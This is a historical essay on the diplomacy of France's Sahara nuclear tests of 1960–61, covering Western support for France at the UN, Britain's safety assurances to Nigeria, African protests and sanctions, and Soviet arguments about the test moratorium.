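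The bargaining that did take place was about NATO. By August 1960 France had offered full cooperation in the alliance as part of a proposed exchange involving Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960). Dillon told the National Security Council that the whole problem of sharing nuclear weapons was the problem of France, and that he feared the other allies would be jealous if France received special help (the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 457th Meeting of the National Security Council*). American officials worried about who would control the weapons in Europe and what the Germans or Italians might ask for next, and a French promise to stop testing would not have settled either question.

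In April 1961, a Kennedy administration paper on whether to resume testing warned that if the great powers tested, they would seriously weaken their ability to dissuade others from doing so. The paper, reproduced in the *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* at Geneva, did not mention France, which fired Gerboise Verte within days.

### Two votes against the African and Asian resolution

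The United States and Britain had to take a public position in November 1959, when the UN General Assembly debated a resolution drafted by African and Asian states that asked France not to test in the Sahara. *A-Test in Sahara*, a newspaper report from New York, said that diplomats saw a speech by David Ormsby-Gore as a sign of British support for France, and that French sources also counted on Washington's support.

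Britain offered an alternative resolution, with Italy and later Peru as co-sponsors. The resolution expressed the hope that France would associate itself with whatever arrangements the three powers worked out for suspending tests, and asked France to take full account of the views expressed in the debate. When asked which views, Ormsby-Gore said all of them, which would have included those of France's supporters.

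Several delegates thought the British text useless or even harmful. In the UN General Assembly's *Question of French nuclear tests in the Sahara* (1959), the record of the debate on 12 November, Ecuador's delegate objected that it approved French testing until France chose to join a future agreement. Lebanon's delegate called it pointless because de Gaulle had made clear two days earlier that France would not join. Ormsby-Gore had also complained that the African and Asian draft was the first to single out a country by name. Ceylon's delegate, Claude Corea, answered that only one country was about to test, and that everyone would know which one even if the text didn't name it (UN General Assembly record of 10 November).

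The United States and Britain both voted against the African and Asian resolution, which passed easily. They were not simply following the alliance, because NATO was divided. The committee vote, which the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had printed in Hansard (1959), the record of the British parliament, allows a count of the members that belonged to the UN:

| Vote in committee | NATO members |
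|---|---|
| For the resolution | Canada, Iceland, Norway |
| Abstained | Denmark, Greece, Turkey |
| Against | Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, the United States |

Six NATO governments declined to vote with France, and there is no sign that France punished them for it. Britain looked more isolated in the Commonwealth, the association of Britain and its former colonies. Canada, New Zealand, India, Pakistan, Ceylon, Ghana and Malaya voted for the resolution, and Australia abstained. South Africa was the only member to join Britain in voting against it.

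By the final vote on 20 November, Latin American delegations had softened the wording and votes against had fallen from 26 to 16. Argentina and Chile switched to abstaining and Bolivia to voting in favour, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. Britain still voted against the resolution. A minister later told the Commons that Britain had supported a separate resolution on nuclear tests in general, proposed by Austria, Japan and Sweden, and abstained on an Indian one. The government was willing to ask all countries to stop testing as long as the text did not name France.

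Lloyd had to defend the vote in the House of Commons on 18 November. He argued that the resolution wrongly assumed the French tests would endanger health in other countries, and that the British draft was more realistic. Frank Allaun, a Labour member, asked why the government had encouraged France to proceed if it wanted France to join a test ban. Stephen Swingler, also of Labour, asked whether the government was for or against more nuclear tests, including the French one. Lloyd replied that Britain wanted to suspend all tests and hoped that other powers would join once the three had agreed. He avoided saying what France should do before then, which was the only question the resolution addressed.

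American officials prepared a similar reply for Eisenhower. The *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1959), dated 2 December, suggested an answer if a reporter asked whether the United States, after voting against the resolution, would now use its influence with France on the UN's behalf. The answer was that the United States could best meet the UN's wishes by working for success at Geneva, and that a three-power agreement, "with provision for adherence by other states", would be the most effective step.

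The suggested answer neither promised nor refused to speak to the French. It also assumed that France might join an agreement, although de Gaulle and Moch had both said within the previous month that France would give up testing only as part of nuclear disarmament. The United States and Britain were presenting the Geneva test-ban conference as the remedy for French testing, although France had already told them that it would not be bound by the result.

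### The Harwell Notes

Britain had to do more than vote at the United Nations. Nigeria, which lay across the desert from the test site, was a British colony until October 1960, and London conducted its foreign relations. In February 1959 the Nigerian prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, told his parliament that any protest to France would therefore have to go through the British. Mayoux (2024), in *Britain's Safety Arguments*, uses archives in Britain, France, Nigeria and Senegal to trace what followed.

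Britain's Colonial Office wanted good relations with Nigeria after independence and took the protests seriously, but the Foreign Office refused to become "a letterbox for Nigeria's unreasonable approaches" to the French. The two departments could agree on reassuring the Nigerians, since this did not require asking Paris to change its plans. When Balewa came to England to protest in September 1959, officials gave his delegation a scientific paper, the Harwell Notes, named after Britain's main atomic research centre. The Harwell Notes concluded that the French tests would be safe and that the Harmattan, the winter wind that blows from the Sahara towards West Africa, could not interfere with the fallout.

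The scientists had no French information, so they relied on Britain's own tests in Australia and assumed that the first French bomb would yield between 10 and 30 kilotons. The Ministry of Defence had advised that nobody could say whether the tests would be safe. It had also warned in August that an explosion of more than 25 kilotons might create a health risk in neighbouring countries, and the top of the scientists' range was above that threshold.

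Shortly after Balewa's visit, a French source told the British that the yield would be closer to 80 kilotons. British officials did not revise the notes. An internal document of 22 October acknowledged that the higher figure would lead the Nigerians "rightly" to reject the reassuring conclusions. Gerboise Bleue yielded 60 to 70 kilotons, at least twice the highest value in the notes.

British assurances then spread well beyond Nigeria. At the UN in November, the Belgian and Italian delegates cited British and American statements to support France's claim that the test would harm no one. Lloyd told the Commons on 18 November that the supposed danger to health was a "false assumption", nearly a month after officials had written that the Nigerians would be right to doubt the notes. Mayoux does not say whether Lloyd knew of the higher yield. The French government was delighted with its copy of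 the notes and thought the British arguments more convincing than its own.

After the visit, the British set up monitoring stations in Nigeria, which found more fallout from Gerboise Bleue than expected. The health minister told parliament on 1 March that the highest dose was still far below the recommended annual limit (Hansard, 1960). By that standard, the notes' conclusion was defensible, but it had no sound basis, and the officials who left the notes unchanged knew that a central assumption was wrong. British scientists were privately surprised by the amount and pattern of fallout, but they pressed for a joint report that blamed unusual weather, partly because a franker explanation might draw attention to Britain's own tests in Australia. Their colleagues in Nigeria wanted the report to warn that radioactivity could build up if France kept testing, but the published version omitted this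 warning.

At the end of March 1960, while the scientists were still arguing over the wording of the report, the British government finally decided to ask France to postpone its next test until 15 April. That was the deadline for African and Asian states to collect the 42 signatures they needed for an emergency session of the UN General Assembly. France fired Gerboise Blanche on 1 April, before the request could have any effect. A two-week delay would have helped Britain past that awkward deadline without changing the French programme.

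This damaged Britain's standing in Nigeria. The *Ghana Times*, which belonged to Ghana's governing party, mocked Balewa for accepting "lollipops" from British scientists, and his opponents at home took up the accusation. After the Nigerian parliament debated the tests in April 1960, the governor-general, James Robertson, admitted that he had taken Nigerian friendship for granted. When France exploded its third device that December, Nigeria asked the French ambassador for information. He gave none and instead quoted the safety arguments that British scientists had written before France had tested anything (Mayoux 2026, *Beyond the Cold War and decolonization*). Five days after the first test, the director of the CIA told the National Security Council (1960) that Ghanaian newspapers were attacking both the United States and Britain for failing to stop it.

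### French suspicions of British sabotage

Mayoux, citing a note of about July 1961 from Cameroon's embassy in Lagos, reports that French-speaking circles accused the British of trying to undermine the French atomic programme. The suspicion had some basis. Britain passed on Nigerian protests, set up stations to measure French fallout, and had privileged access to American weapons secrets. Nigeria had also expelled the French ambassador by the date of the note, and a Frenchman in Lagos might well have suspected British involvement.

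The archives give much more support to the view that Britain helped France. Mayoux concludes that Britain eased the start of French testing "perhaps more than any other country", by shielding France at the UN and supplying it with safety arguments. In November 1959, while the UN debate was still going on, French officials thanked the British for their efforts.

O'Driscoll and Mayoux agree that Britain was sympathetic but differ on why. O'Driscoll stresses Macmillan's larger aims concerning Europe and the summit. Mayoux sees the policy as less deliberate, the result of a dispute between two departments with different clients. The Harwell Notes fit Mayoux's account better, since Macmillan's European plans did not require British scientists to vouch for a bomb they knew almost nothing about. O'Driscoll's account better explains the UN vote, where Macmillan would have preferred to abstain but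 his government went to some trouble to avoid offending de Gaulle.

British help reduced France's embarrassment, but France had fixed the date and site long before and ignored the resolution when it passed. An ally could have made use of French doubts about the tests. In October 1958 Moch, who would defend the tests at the UN a year later, wrote privately to Couve de Murville of his "deep conviction that we cannot conduct tests on this continent". American and British pressure might have strengthened people like him, or it might equally have confirmed de Gaulle's belief that France could not depend on its allies. Neither government applied such pressure, so the fact that France went ahead is poor evidence that it could not have been restrained.

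### What the allies knew about the French tests

In 1961 the Soviet government accused France of testing on behalf of NATO, so that the United States and Britain could benefit from the results without breaking their own promises not to test. Supporting that charge would require evidence that France gave its allies the test data, or at least that they wanted it. Most of what is known about the first two tests suggests otherwise.

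France shared some information with Britain. The warning that the first bomb would yield about 80 kilotons came from a French source, and Mayoux explains that the French hoped to present a common European front against African critics. After the explosion, J. A. T. Dawson, the main British scientist on the joint fallout committee, was in touch with Georges Dando of the French army's technical section. Both men promoted the explanation that unusual weather had carried the fallout south. Dawson assured his colleagues in Nigeria that the language barrier had kept him from learning much more from Dando, but Mayoux is skeptical of this excuse. These contacts concerned the expected size of the explosion and where the debris went, and are not evidence that Britain received measurements of how the bomb worked.

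The British sent Canberra jets to Libya to collect radioactive particles from the test cloud, which chemists can analyse to learn a good deal about a bomb's materials and performance. The Canberras missed the cloud and collected no samples, though their crews saw American bombers. The US Air Force had sent four sampling aircraft to Wheelus Air Base in Libya, which collected both particles and gas. On 1 March the British health minister said that the only official fallout observations available to the government from outside the United Kingdom came from stations in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Gambia.

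France may have shared some information despite the flights, because governments check what their allies tell them. But the Americans do not seem to have had a reliable French account even of the fallout. Five days after the explosion, Herter told the National Security Council that one source reported the cloud moving southeast and another reported it heading for Japan, and he wondered how both could be true.

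The strongest evidence against the charge comes from McCone's meeting in Paris. Couture asked whether the United States would like to send a mission to France to learn more about French progress, hoping that this would help France qualify for American help. McCone declined. Couture would have had less reason to make the offer if Washington had already been receiving French data, and a government that was using France to test for it would have had every reason to accept.

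The United States also seems to have had little to gain technically from the French tests. It had far more test data and had possessed hydrogen bombs for years, while France was still working on its first usable fission bomb. Knowing how far its ally had got would have been useful intelligence, but it would not have improved American weapons much.

There is much less evidence about the third and fourth tests, which took place after that meeting. Censors have also removed most of what the CIA director told the council about Gerboise Bleue, and more than fifty lines from Dillon's remarks that summer on nuclear sharing. Informal exchanges between scientists or officers may have left no trace in diplomatic files. Judging by the surviving record, an organised transfer of French test results is unlikely, but some information could have passed privately.

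The allies had no common policy on testing. On 3 September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed its tests, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, without inspection. Two days later the American embassy in Paris sent Washington a secret telegram that a State Department list of documents summarises as "French disassociation" from the statement. Joining the offer would have restricted France little at that moment, since it was about to move its Sahara tests underground. But France would have had to accept a ban that left American, British and Soviet stocks untouched, which Couve de Murville had ruled out in July. It would also have had to give up the option of open-air tests elsewhere, which it later took up in Polynesia.

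## Opposition in Africa and at the United Nations

While France's allies declined to press it over the tests, African governments mostly did so, with far less to bargain with. Most of the continent was still under European rule in 1959, and its few independent states could withhold nothing as valuable to France as the nuclear secrets it wanted from the United States. They could appeal to Paris, gather votes at the United Nations, and make it harder for French companies and diplomats to operate in their countries.

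### Ghana's note and the French reply

The protests began almost two years before the first explosion. In April 1958 a conference of independent African states in Accra, Ghana, condemned all nuclear tests and the planned Sahara tests in particular. Liberia protested to France that September. On 3 July 1959 Ghana sent France a note asking it to abandon the tests and citing scientists' warnings of danger to West Africans. France had rejected the request by 6 July, according to *Your Visit to Paris* (1959), a secret United Nations briefing for the Secretary-General.

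Ghana's leader, Kwame Nkrumah, claimed to speak for all Africans, but France quickly found African leaders who disagreed. The French Community, which joined France with most of its African territories, held a council in Madagascar that same week. African representatives in the Community then accused Ghana of meddling in their affairs and defended the French bomb as partly theirs, because the French constitution made defence a shared responsibility. Mayoux notes that Nkrumah could no longer claim to represent a united continent.

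The Community also became divided. By August the governing party of French Sudan, now Mali, had joined the opposition to the tests. At another council in September, the French armed forces minister, Pierre Guillaumat, showed maps suggesting that fewer people lived near Reggane than near the American and Soviet test sites. French Sudan's Modibo Keita told him his claims about the Harmattan wind were false. Several other leaders asked only that France not publicize the tests.

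In Nigeria, much of the opposition came from outside government. The mathematician Chike Obi organised the country's first anti-nuclear demonstration and called for a boycott of French businesses. The anti-colonial campaigner Olufunmilayo Ransome-Kuti mobilised women's groups. Scientists at Ibadan wrote anonymously in the press that winds could carry radioactive particles hundreds of kilometres. This challenged France's main argument for testing at Reggane, which was that the site was remote.

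The Sahara Protest Team, a small international group based in Accra, tried to reach the test site. It wanted to stop the tests "or at least to embarrass the French government", according to Swarthmore College's *International team campaigns against nuclear testing in Africa*. In January 1960 seven members got 66 miles into French territory before the authorities forcibly returned them to Ghana. This was their third attempt, according to the newspaper report *Protest Team Stopped*.

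### From 51 votes to 83

Morocco brought the dispute to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1959. Sudan's delegate told the Assembly's main political committee that France was offering "an unconvincing array of figures" on a question that was also political, legal and moral, according to the UN General Assembly record. *Sahara A-Test In Spite Of U.N. Vote* reported that Guinea's delegate, Ismail Touré, accused Jules Moch of bringing two African puppets to New York in his luggage.

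On 20 November the Assembly adopted resolution 1379 (XIV), which expressed grave concern at France's intention to test and asked France to refrain. The vote was 51 to 16, with 15 abstentions. The UN General Assembly voting record shows that every African member except South Africa voted for the resolution. Denmark, which had abstained in committee, also voted for it, bringing the number of NATO supporters to four.

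The African and Asian states had shown that most governments opposed the tests, but the resolution was only a recommendation, so France could ignore it without breaking any legal obligation. The Security Council could issue binding orders, but France had a veto there.

After Gerboise Bleue, the same states tried to call a special session, but the UN Secretary-General's *Request for the summoning of a special session of the General Assembly* (1960) records that they fell short of the 42 supporters they needed. At least ten of the governments that had voted for the resolution in November therefore did not support the session. By then France had fired its second device, and the police killings of Black protesters at Sharpeville in South Africa on 21 March had replaced the tests as the most urgent African issue.

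The Assembly returned to the subject on 20 December 1960 with two resolutions on testing in general. Both urged the three powers to continue their voluntary suspension, and the second also asked other states to refrain from testing. The votes, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *960th Plenary Meeting* (1960), were much more lopsided than the year before:

| Resolution | Request | For | Against | Abstained |
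|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1379 (XIV), November 1959 | France should refrain from testing in the Sahara | 51 | 16 | 15 |
| 1577 (XV), December 1960 | The three powers should continue their suspension | 88 | 0 | 5 |
| 1578 (XV), December 1960 | The three powers should continue, and other states should refrain | 83 | 0 | 11 |

France and the United States abstained on both December resolutions, while Britain voted for both. The Assembly had grown to 99 members, mainly because many African colonies had become independent that year. Nine African states that had been under French rule in January voted for resolution 1578.

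France was the only state outside the moratorium that was then testing, so the request to "other states" applied mainly to France. Leaving out its name made the resolution easier to support, but also easier for France to treat as addressed to others. France fired Gerboise Rouge one week later, and the unopposed resolution had no more visible effect on the French programme than the contested one.

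### The fallout over Nigeria

Soon after the first test, the British privately told Balewa, the Nigerian prime minister, that their monitoring stations had found fallout in his country. He resolved to tell Nigerians "all the facts".

A joint committee of scientists from Britain and Nigeria had to write the report. Only one of the members based in Nigeria was a Nigerian physicist. Staff in Nigeria collected the samples, and Britain's Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston analysed them. According to Mayoux, the British chose Aldermaston over the civilian centre at Harwell partly because their scientists wanted to keep biological interpretation out of the committee's work.

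Both groups had the same measurements, so their dispute over whether to blame the weather or warn of accumulation was about later tests. Total exposure would depend on how many more devices France exploded, how large they were and which way the wind blew, and nobody on the committee knew the French plans.

The published summary omitted the warning and concluded that the fallout was "far less than that which is likely to be dangerous". One British reader noted in the margin that any increase in radiation was potentially harmful, but saw no point in disputing the conclusion, since the Nigerians seemed happy with it.

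The later Gerboise tests were much smaller, and samples taken in four Nigerian cities after the third showed no marked rise in radioactivity. The accumulation that the scientists in Nigeria had feared does not seem to have happened. Their warning was still reasonable in March 1960, and leaving it out made the report misleading. If the weather was to blame, France could wait for better weather, but a risk of accumulation was a reason to stop testing.

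The report also shifted the argument from sovereignty to radiation dose. African critics had claimed that any fallout outside French territory violated other countries' sovereignty. The committee instead compared the fallout with a permissible dose, and by that standard France could spread radioactive debris over Nigeria and still be within the limit.

When the Nigerian parliament debated the tests on 5 April, Balewa did not use the measurements and told members that he was not a nuclear scientist. African and Asian states still had ten days to find signatures for a special session, and evidence of fallout might have helped them. But Balewa had accepted the British assurances, and publishing the figures would have shown that Nkrumah had been right to mock him for it.

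France was collecting its own data in Nigeria. Mayoux reports that French officials posted there secretly received equipment, including a Swedish vacuum cleaner, for measuring radioactivity in air, soil, plants and milk. Their instructions for collecting plant samples included climbing date palms.

### Frozen assets and an expelled ambassador

Ghana froze French assets after the first test, though accounts disagree about the timing. The Spectator's *Portrait of the Week* (1960) reported on 19 February 1960, six days after the first test and six weeks before the second, that Ghana had "immediately" frozen all French assets in the country. Mayoux's 2024 article also places the freeze after the first test. The Press' *A-Tests in Sahara* (1961) instead places a temporary freeze after the second test, and Mayoux's 2026 article describes Nkrumah considering one at that point. He may have been considering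 measures beyond the original freeze.

Morocco recalled its ambassador from Paris after the first test and cancelled a 1956 agreement to coordinate its foreign policy with France. Time's *After the Bomb* described the ambassador arriving at the French foreign ministry to deliver the news. In April, Nigeria's Eastern Region banned French products and companies because the federal government had not acted. It lifted the ban after independence as a gesture of goodwill.

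Nigeria took the strongest action and was the only African country to expel a French ambassador over the tests. On 5 January 1961, nine days after Gerboise Rouge, Balewa expelled Ambassador Raymond Offroy, gave embassy staff 48 hours to leave, and closed Nigerian ports and airports to French ships and planes.

This test had produced no marked rise in fallout, so radiation alone does not explain the timing. Balewa had promised parliament in April 1960 that he would act after independence, and his defence minister had repeated the promise in November. Public anger over the tests was real, but Balewa also had political reasons for acting when he did. He was competing with Nkrumah for influence in Africa and facing an opposition that called his foreign policy timid. On the day he expelled Offroy, he also quietly signed an unpopular defence pact with Britain. Mayoux argues that Balewa used the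 expulsion to offset the pact.

Balewa also warned France that he would take "sterner measures" if it tested again. In April 1961, after hearing that France was preparing a fourth test, his government printed an order to expel French citizens. It mostly named people in key banking posts whose departure would not seriously disrupt business. France readied evacuation planes in neighbouring countries, and Britain warned Balewa about the risk to foreign investment. By the time France fired Gerboise Verte on 25 April, Balewa had dropped the expulsion plan and sought to consult the leaders of French-speaking Africa before taking further action.

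Nigeria's blockade reduced its own revenue from French imports and port fees, and made trade harder for Chad, Niger and Dahomey (now Benin), which used the port of Lagos. Nigeria lifted the blockade in May 1961, citing French assurances that there would be no more tests in the Sahara.

France had indicated only that Gerboise Verte would be its last test above ground. But in February Senegal's foreign minister, Doudou Thiam, had said that according to French government sources there would be no more Sahara tests at all, and in May an African conference at Monrovia, Liberia's capital, repeated the supposed promise. Nigeria gave up its main means of pressure, believing that the pressure had worked. Six months later, France began testing underground in Algeria. De Gaulle, who took Offroy's expulsion personally, refused to restore relations even after Balewa publicly asked for them that October.

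### What the protests changed

As far as the surviving evidence shows, the protests did not lead France to cancel or delay any of the Gerboise tests. The last three explosions were small because France had designed one for a low yield and the other two fell short of their targets, not because of the protests.

The protests had more influence on France's move to underground testing. Days after Ghana's note, the French Community's council mentioned in its announcement that France might test underground to limit fallout. The UN briefing of July 1959 predicted that this would reduce opposition in Europe as well as Africa. It also noted that some experts thought underground tests conflicted less with the direction of the Geneva test-ban conference, because American specialists already doubted that anyone could police a ban on them. France therefore had several reasons to move underground, probably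 including African opposition, and the change made it easier to continue testing.

The prospect of underground testing did not satisfy critics in Accra. On 1 September 1960, amid rumours of such a test, Tawia Adamafio, the general secretary of Ghana's governing party, told a rally to say no to "all nuclear imperialism in Africa", in a speech reprinted by Black Agenda Report. He objected to France using African land for tests at all, even underground.

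The underground tests left waste in Algeria. On 1 November 2026 the Algerian government began a second clean-up campaign, at the site of the Béryl test, and accused France of withholding maps of the burial sites (allAfrica, *Le pays lance une nouvelle opération d'assainissement d'un ancien site nucléaire français*, 2026). Sabrina Sebaihi, a French deputy, had pressed her government about the maps that September (Hamadi, *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie*, 2026).

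Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. A pleading in the case cited the African appeals against the Saharan tests as early evidence that neighbouring countries had not accepted French assurances of safety.

African governments had little leverage over those running the French programme. Corsicans had stopped plans for a test site on their island because French politicians needed their cooperation and votes. Ghana, Morocco and Nigeria could only increase the harm to French interests from a policy that de Gaulle already valued highly, and some of their reprisals hurt their own countries as much as France.

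### The neutral states and the Soviet resumption

In the summer of 1961, it looked as though one of the three powers observing the moratorium might resume testing. On 28 July, India's ambassador to the United Nations, C. S. Jha, asked the General Assembly to discuss this danger. In *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests*, Jha (1961) argued that any state that resumed testing would be primarily responsible for the resulting deterioration. He wanted all states to refrain from testing, including those outside the moratorium.

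The Soviet Union announced its new tests on 30 August, as leaders of about two dozen neutral states, including Ghana and Morocco, were gathering in Belgrade, Yugoslavia. Time reported that the delegates were shocked and that even the most cautious spoke sharply. Lawrence Borha, the secretary-general of Nigeria's Trade Union Congress, recalled that the Soviet Union had professed solidarity with Nigerians campaigning against the French tests. He said its decision "makes nonsense of her claim to be working for world peace".

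Borha judged France and the Soviet Union by the same standard, but the Belgrade conference treated the Soviet Union more leniently than the General Assembly had treated France. Its final declaration called on all countries to resume the moratorium but did not name the Soviet Union, which had just broken it. Time, which was unsympathetic to neutral governments, wrote that Khrushchev had frightened them into pressing the West for concessions over Berlin.

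Fear probably played a part, but the two cases also differed. France had been preparing to explode bombs in Africa while fighting a colonial war there, so African states had a more direct grievance. In September 1961 the neutral leaders were worried about a war over Berlin and wanted Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate. Publicly condemning one side might have made it harder for them to mediate. But the Soviet tests were far larger than the French ones, and the milder response to them left the neutral leaders open to the charge of a double standard.

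American officials saw the neutral reaction as an opportunity. On 31 August Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, advised giving neutral countries a day or two to react. He also suggested that Kennedy ask the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, whether he still stood by the July memorandum. Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*, proposed a Security Council resolution asking the Soviet Union to reverse its decision and all other countries not to test, "even if the French protest". He wanted Kennedy to announce American tests only after the General Assembly had voted and the Soviet Union had rejected a final appeal from the United States and Britain. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, before the Belgrade conference ended.

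The General Assembly eventually addressed the Soviet Union by name, appealing to it on 27 October 1961 not to explode a planned 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb three days later.

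## How the Soviet Union used the French tests to justify its own

When neutral leaders deplored its new tests in September 1961, the Soviet government replied that the West had never really stopped testing because France belonged to NATO, and that a French explosion counted against the United States and Britain as well. Soviet officials took two years to reach this position, and their original promise on testing did not mention France.

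### The pledge of August 1959

On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government resolved not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons". It would be free of the pledge only if those powers resumed testing. *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, gives the wording in English from the Soviet news agency TASS.

"The Western Powers" could have meant only the United States and Britain, the Soviet Union's partners at the Geneva test-ban conference. The rest of the announcement supports this reading, because the Soviet government declared itself ready to sign a test ban at once "with the American and British Governments". The pledge's reference to resuming tests also supports it, because France had not yet exploded a nuclear device in August 1959. On this reading, a French test would leave the pledge in force.

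But France was a Western power in the ordinary sense. Its bomb program was common knowledge, and French officials announced the next day that the Soviet decision did not bind them. The Soviet government could have excluded France from the condition by writing "the United States and Britain". Naming France would have forced it to decide within six months whether to resume testing. The vague phrase let it put off that decision and keep the option of resuming, though nothing shows that anyone in Moscow chose the words for this purpose.

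### Khrushchev as de Gaulle's guest

France exploded Gerboise Bleue on 13 February 1960. If France counted as a Western power, the Soviet Union could have claimed the right to resume testing immediately. It kept to the moratorium, probably in part because Khrushchev was due in Paris the following month, where he would be the first Soviet leader officially received by a French president.

Spiridonova (2014), in *La visite de N. S. Khrouchtchev en France*, a master's thesis on the visit, writes that Khrushchev needed diplomatic successes abroad while he cut military spending at home. De Gaulle was using his contacts with Moscow to show his independence within the Western bloc. If Khrushchev hoped to widen the gap between France and the United States, he had little reason to treat the French bomb as an American one. A Soviet return to testing would also have endangered the Geneva conference,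 which was approaching its best chance of agreement, and the four-power summit planned for May.

The French fired Gerboise Blanche on 1 April, during Khrushchev's visit to France from 23 March to 3 April. He and de Gaulle held talks that same day, according to the list of Soviet records in Wettig (2015), *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964*. The next day the Soviet delegation drew up a protocol on scientific cooperation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It was an odd time to offer France cooperation on atomic energy if Soviet leaders already regarded French tests as a Western breach of the moratorium.

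Six weeks later Khrushchev did treat the Western allies as one side, but in the dispute over the U-2 spy plane. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960) is a Soviet record of his meeting with de Gaulle on 15 May 1960, just before the Paris summit collapsed. De Gaulle called the incident a matter for Washington and Moscow to settle. Khrushchev disagreed, saying that the Soviet Union was "confronted by three Western countries" and that the United States was the ally of the other two. De Gaulle replied that French solidarity with the Americans was "intended for times of war" and that France had taken no part in planning the flights. Khrushchev said that he respected de Gaulle's wish for an independent policy, although he thought that de Gaulle was siding with the United States on this occasion.

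A year later, the Soviet and French governments could have had the same argument about nuclear tests. Khrushchev held allies responsible for one another's conduct. De Gaulle thought that an alliance for war did not make France a party to its allies' actions in peacetime, and he would presumably have said that its allies were not a party to what France did without them.

### A threat over American explosions

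France had tested twice by the summer of 1960, but on 21 July the Soviet Union threatened to resume testing over a planned American programme. The United States planned a series of underground research explosions, mainly to improve methods of identifying underground nuclear tests. Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate at Geneva, said the real aim was to develop new weapons. He said that as soon as the Americans went ahead, the Soviet Union would feel free to resume its own tests, and in effect obliged to do so for its defence. Wadsworth, the American delegate, objected to his "arrogant tone" and said the United States would not be threatened. An agency report in The Press, *Russia Threatens to Resume A-Tests* (1960), called the session the conference's most acrimonious for more than a year.

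An American explosion would have met the condition of August 1959 under any interpretation, so Tsarapkin did not need to explain why it would release his government. The threat could also realistically influence the United States, which was taking part in the Geneva talks and could cancel its own programme, whereas nobody at Geneva could promise to stop the French. The Americans did not carry out the explosions during the moratorium.

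Khrushchev may have been losing interest in the moratorium by October 1960. Menzies, the Australian prime minister, recalled him saying that month that the suspension of tests was becoming less important.

### The 15 May warning

When France fired Gerboise Verte on 25 April 1961, Moscow Radio said that the explosion had set back the search for a test ban. *Izvestia*, the Soviet government's newspaper, called it surprising that the French had exploded another bomb "in these difficult hours for France". At Geneva, however, Tsarapkin did not mention the explosion. According to the Press's *A-Test by France* (1961), observers connected his silence with the generals' revolt in Algiers. The French Communist Party had instructions to support de Gaulle against the rebels, and a formal Soviet protest would have been awkward. The observers were guessing from outside the Soviet delegation, but their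 explanation fits Khrushchev's behaviour a year earlier, when he put relations with de Gaulle ahead of his objections to the French tests.

Twenty days later, with the revolt over, Tsarapkin delivered the 15 May warning. He said his government had authorised him to accuse France and its military allies of having "flouted United Nations resolutions" by the French tests. He warned that continued French tests would create conditions that "might oblige" the Soviet Union to resume its own, and extended the warning to tests by any other NATO member. He claimed that Britain and the United States had encouraged the French and benefited from the resulting information, so the West would be wholly responsible if the conference collapsed. *Test Ban Talks* (The Press, 1961) reports that both Western delegates denied giving France advice or help, or receiving information about its tests.

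Tsarapkin wrongly accused France of testing hydrogen weapons as well as atomic ones. All four Gerboise devices were fission bombs, and two had performed badly.

His warning removed the doubt about whether France counted. It was also more cautious than his threat of July 1960, since he now said only that the Soviet Union "might" have to resume testing. In effect, a single French test could now give the Soviet government a reason to leave a moratorium that de Gaulle had never joined.

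Tsarapkin would probably be able to invoke his warning before long, because France planned to go on testing underground in Algeria and he had not limited the warning to atmospheric tests. The United States and Britain could prevent this only by persuading France to stop, which they had not seriously tried to do. The warning was consistent with a Soviet wish to save the moratorium, since it gave them a reason to try, but also with a wish to leave it, since it would make leaving easier to defend.

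### Vienna and the note of 5 July

When Khrushchev and Kennedy met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June, Khrushchev handed over a memorandum on nuclear testing. As summarised in NZPA-Reuter's *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia*, the memorandum did not mention France. It covered the three-man control council, the number of inspections and the length of the pause in small underground tests. The Soviet government proposed to treat a test ban as part of general and complete disarmament, its programme for abolishing all armies and weapons, and so "solve both problems together".

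On 15 June, Khrushchev (1961) brought up France again in a broadcast to the Soviet public about the meeting. He called it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union was seeking an agreement with the Western powers while their ally went on testing and declared that the talks did not bind it. He said this allowed France to perfect nuclear weapons in the interests of its Western allies.

He added that other countries might follow France's example once they had the necessary science and technology. De Gaulle wanted his own bomb so that France could have an independent policy. Other members of the Western alliances might also refuse to rely on a test-ban treaty that let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

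These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If France was building a bomb because it did not want to depend on its allies, it was unlikely to carry out their tests for them. Both could still be true, because a bomb built for French independence would add to the weapons facing the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev did not make that connection. His point about other countries is more convincing because it requires no secret arrangement between Paris and Washington. It depends only on the fact that a ban among three powers would leave all other countries free to catch up.

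On 5 July the Soviet government answered an American note of 17 June, in a text reproduced in the United Nations' *Вербальная нота Постоянного представительства Союза Советских Социалистических Республик при Организации Объединенных Наций* (1961). The Americans had complained that they had run the "risk" of refraining from tests for almost three years with no international agreement, and could not do so indefinitely. The Soviet government replied that the risk was really its own, because while it refrained from testing, France could improve nuclear weapons in the interests of the United States as well.

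The American and Soviet governments were now each describing the moratorium as more dangerous to themselves than to the other side. The Americans worried that they might fail to detect Soviet tests, while the Soviet government could point to four French explosions that were public knowledge.

In the note, the Soviet government also recalled its 1959 pledge but worded the condition differently. In the English version of the original pledge, the condition was that the Western powers should not "resume" testing. The condition in the Russian note was that they should not "undertake" explosions, a verb that could apply to a country testing for the first time. Translation may explain some of the difference. The Soviet government added that it had strictly kept its pledge even though France was testing regularly. It did not make clear whether the pledge had covered France or only the United States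 and Britain. If the pledge had covered France, the Soviet government was claiming to have shown patience after the other side broke the terms; otherwise, it had simply done what it promised.

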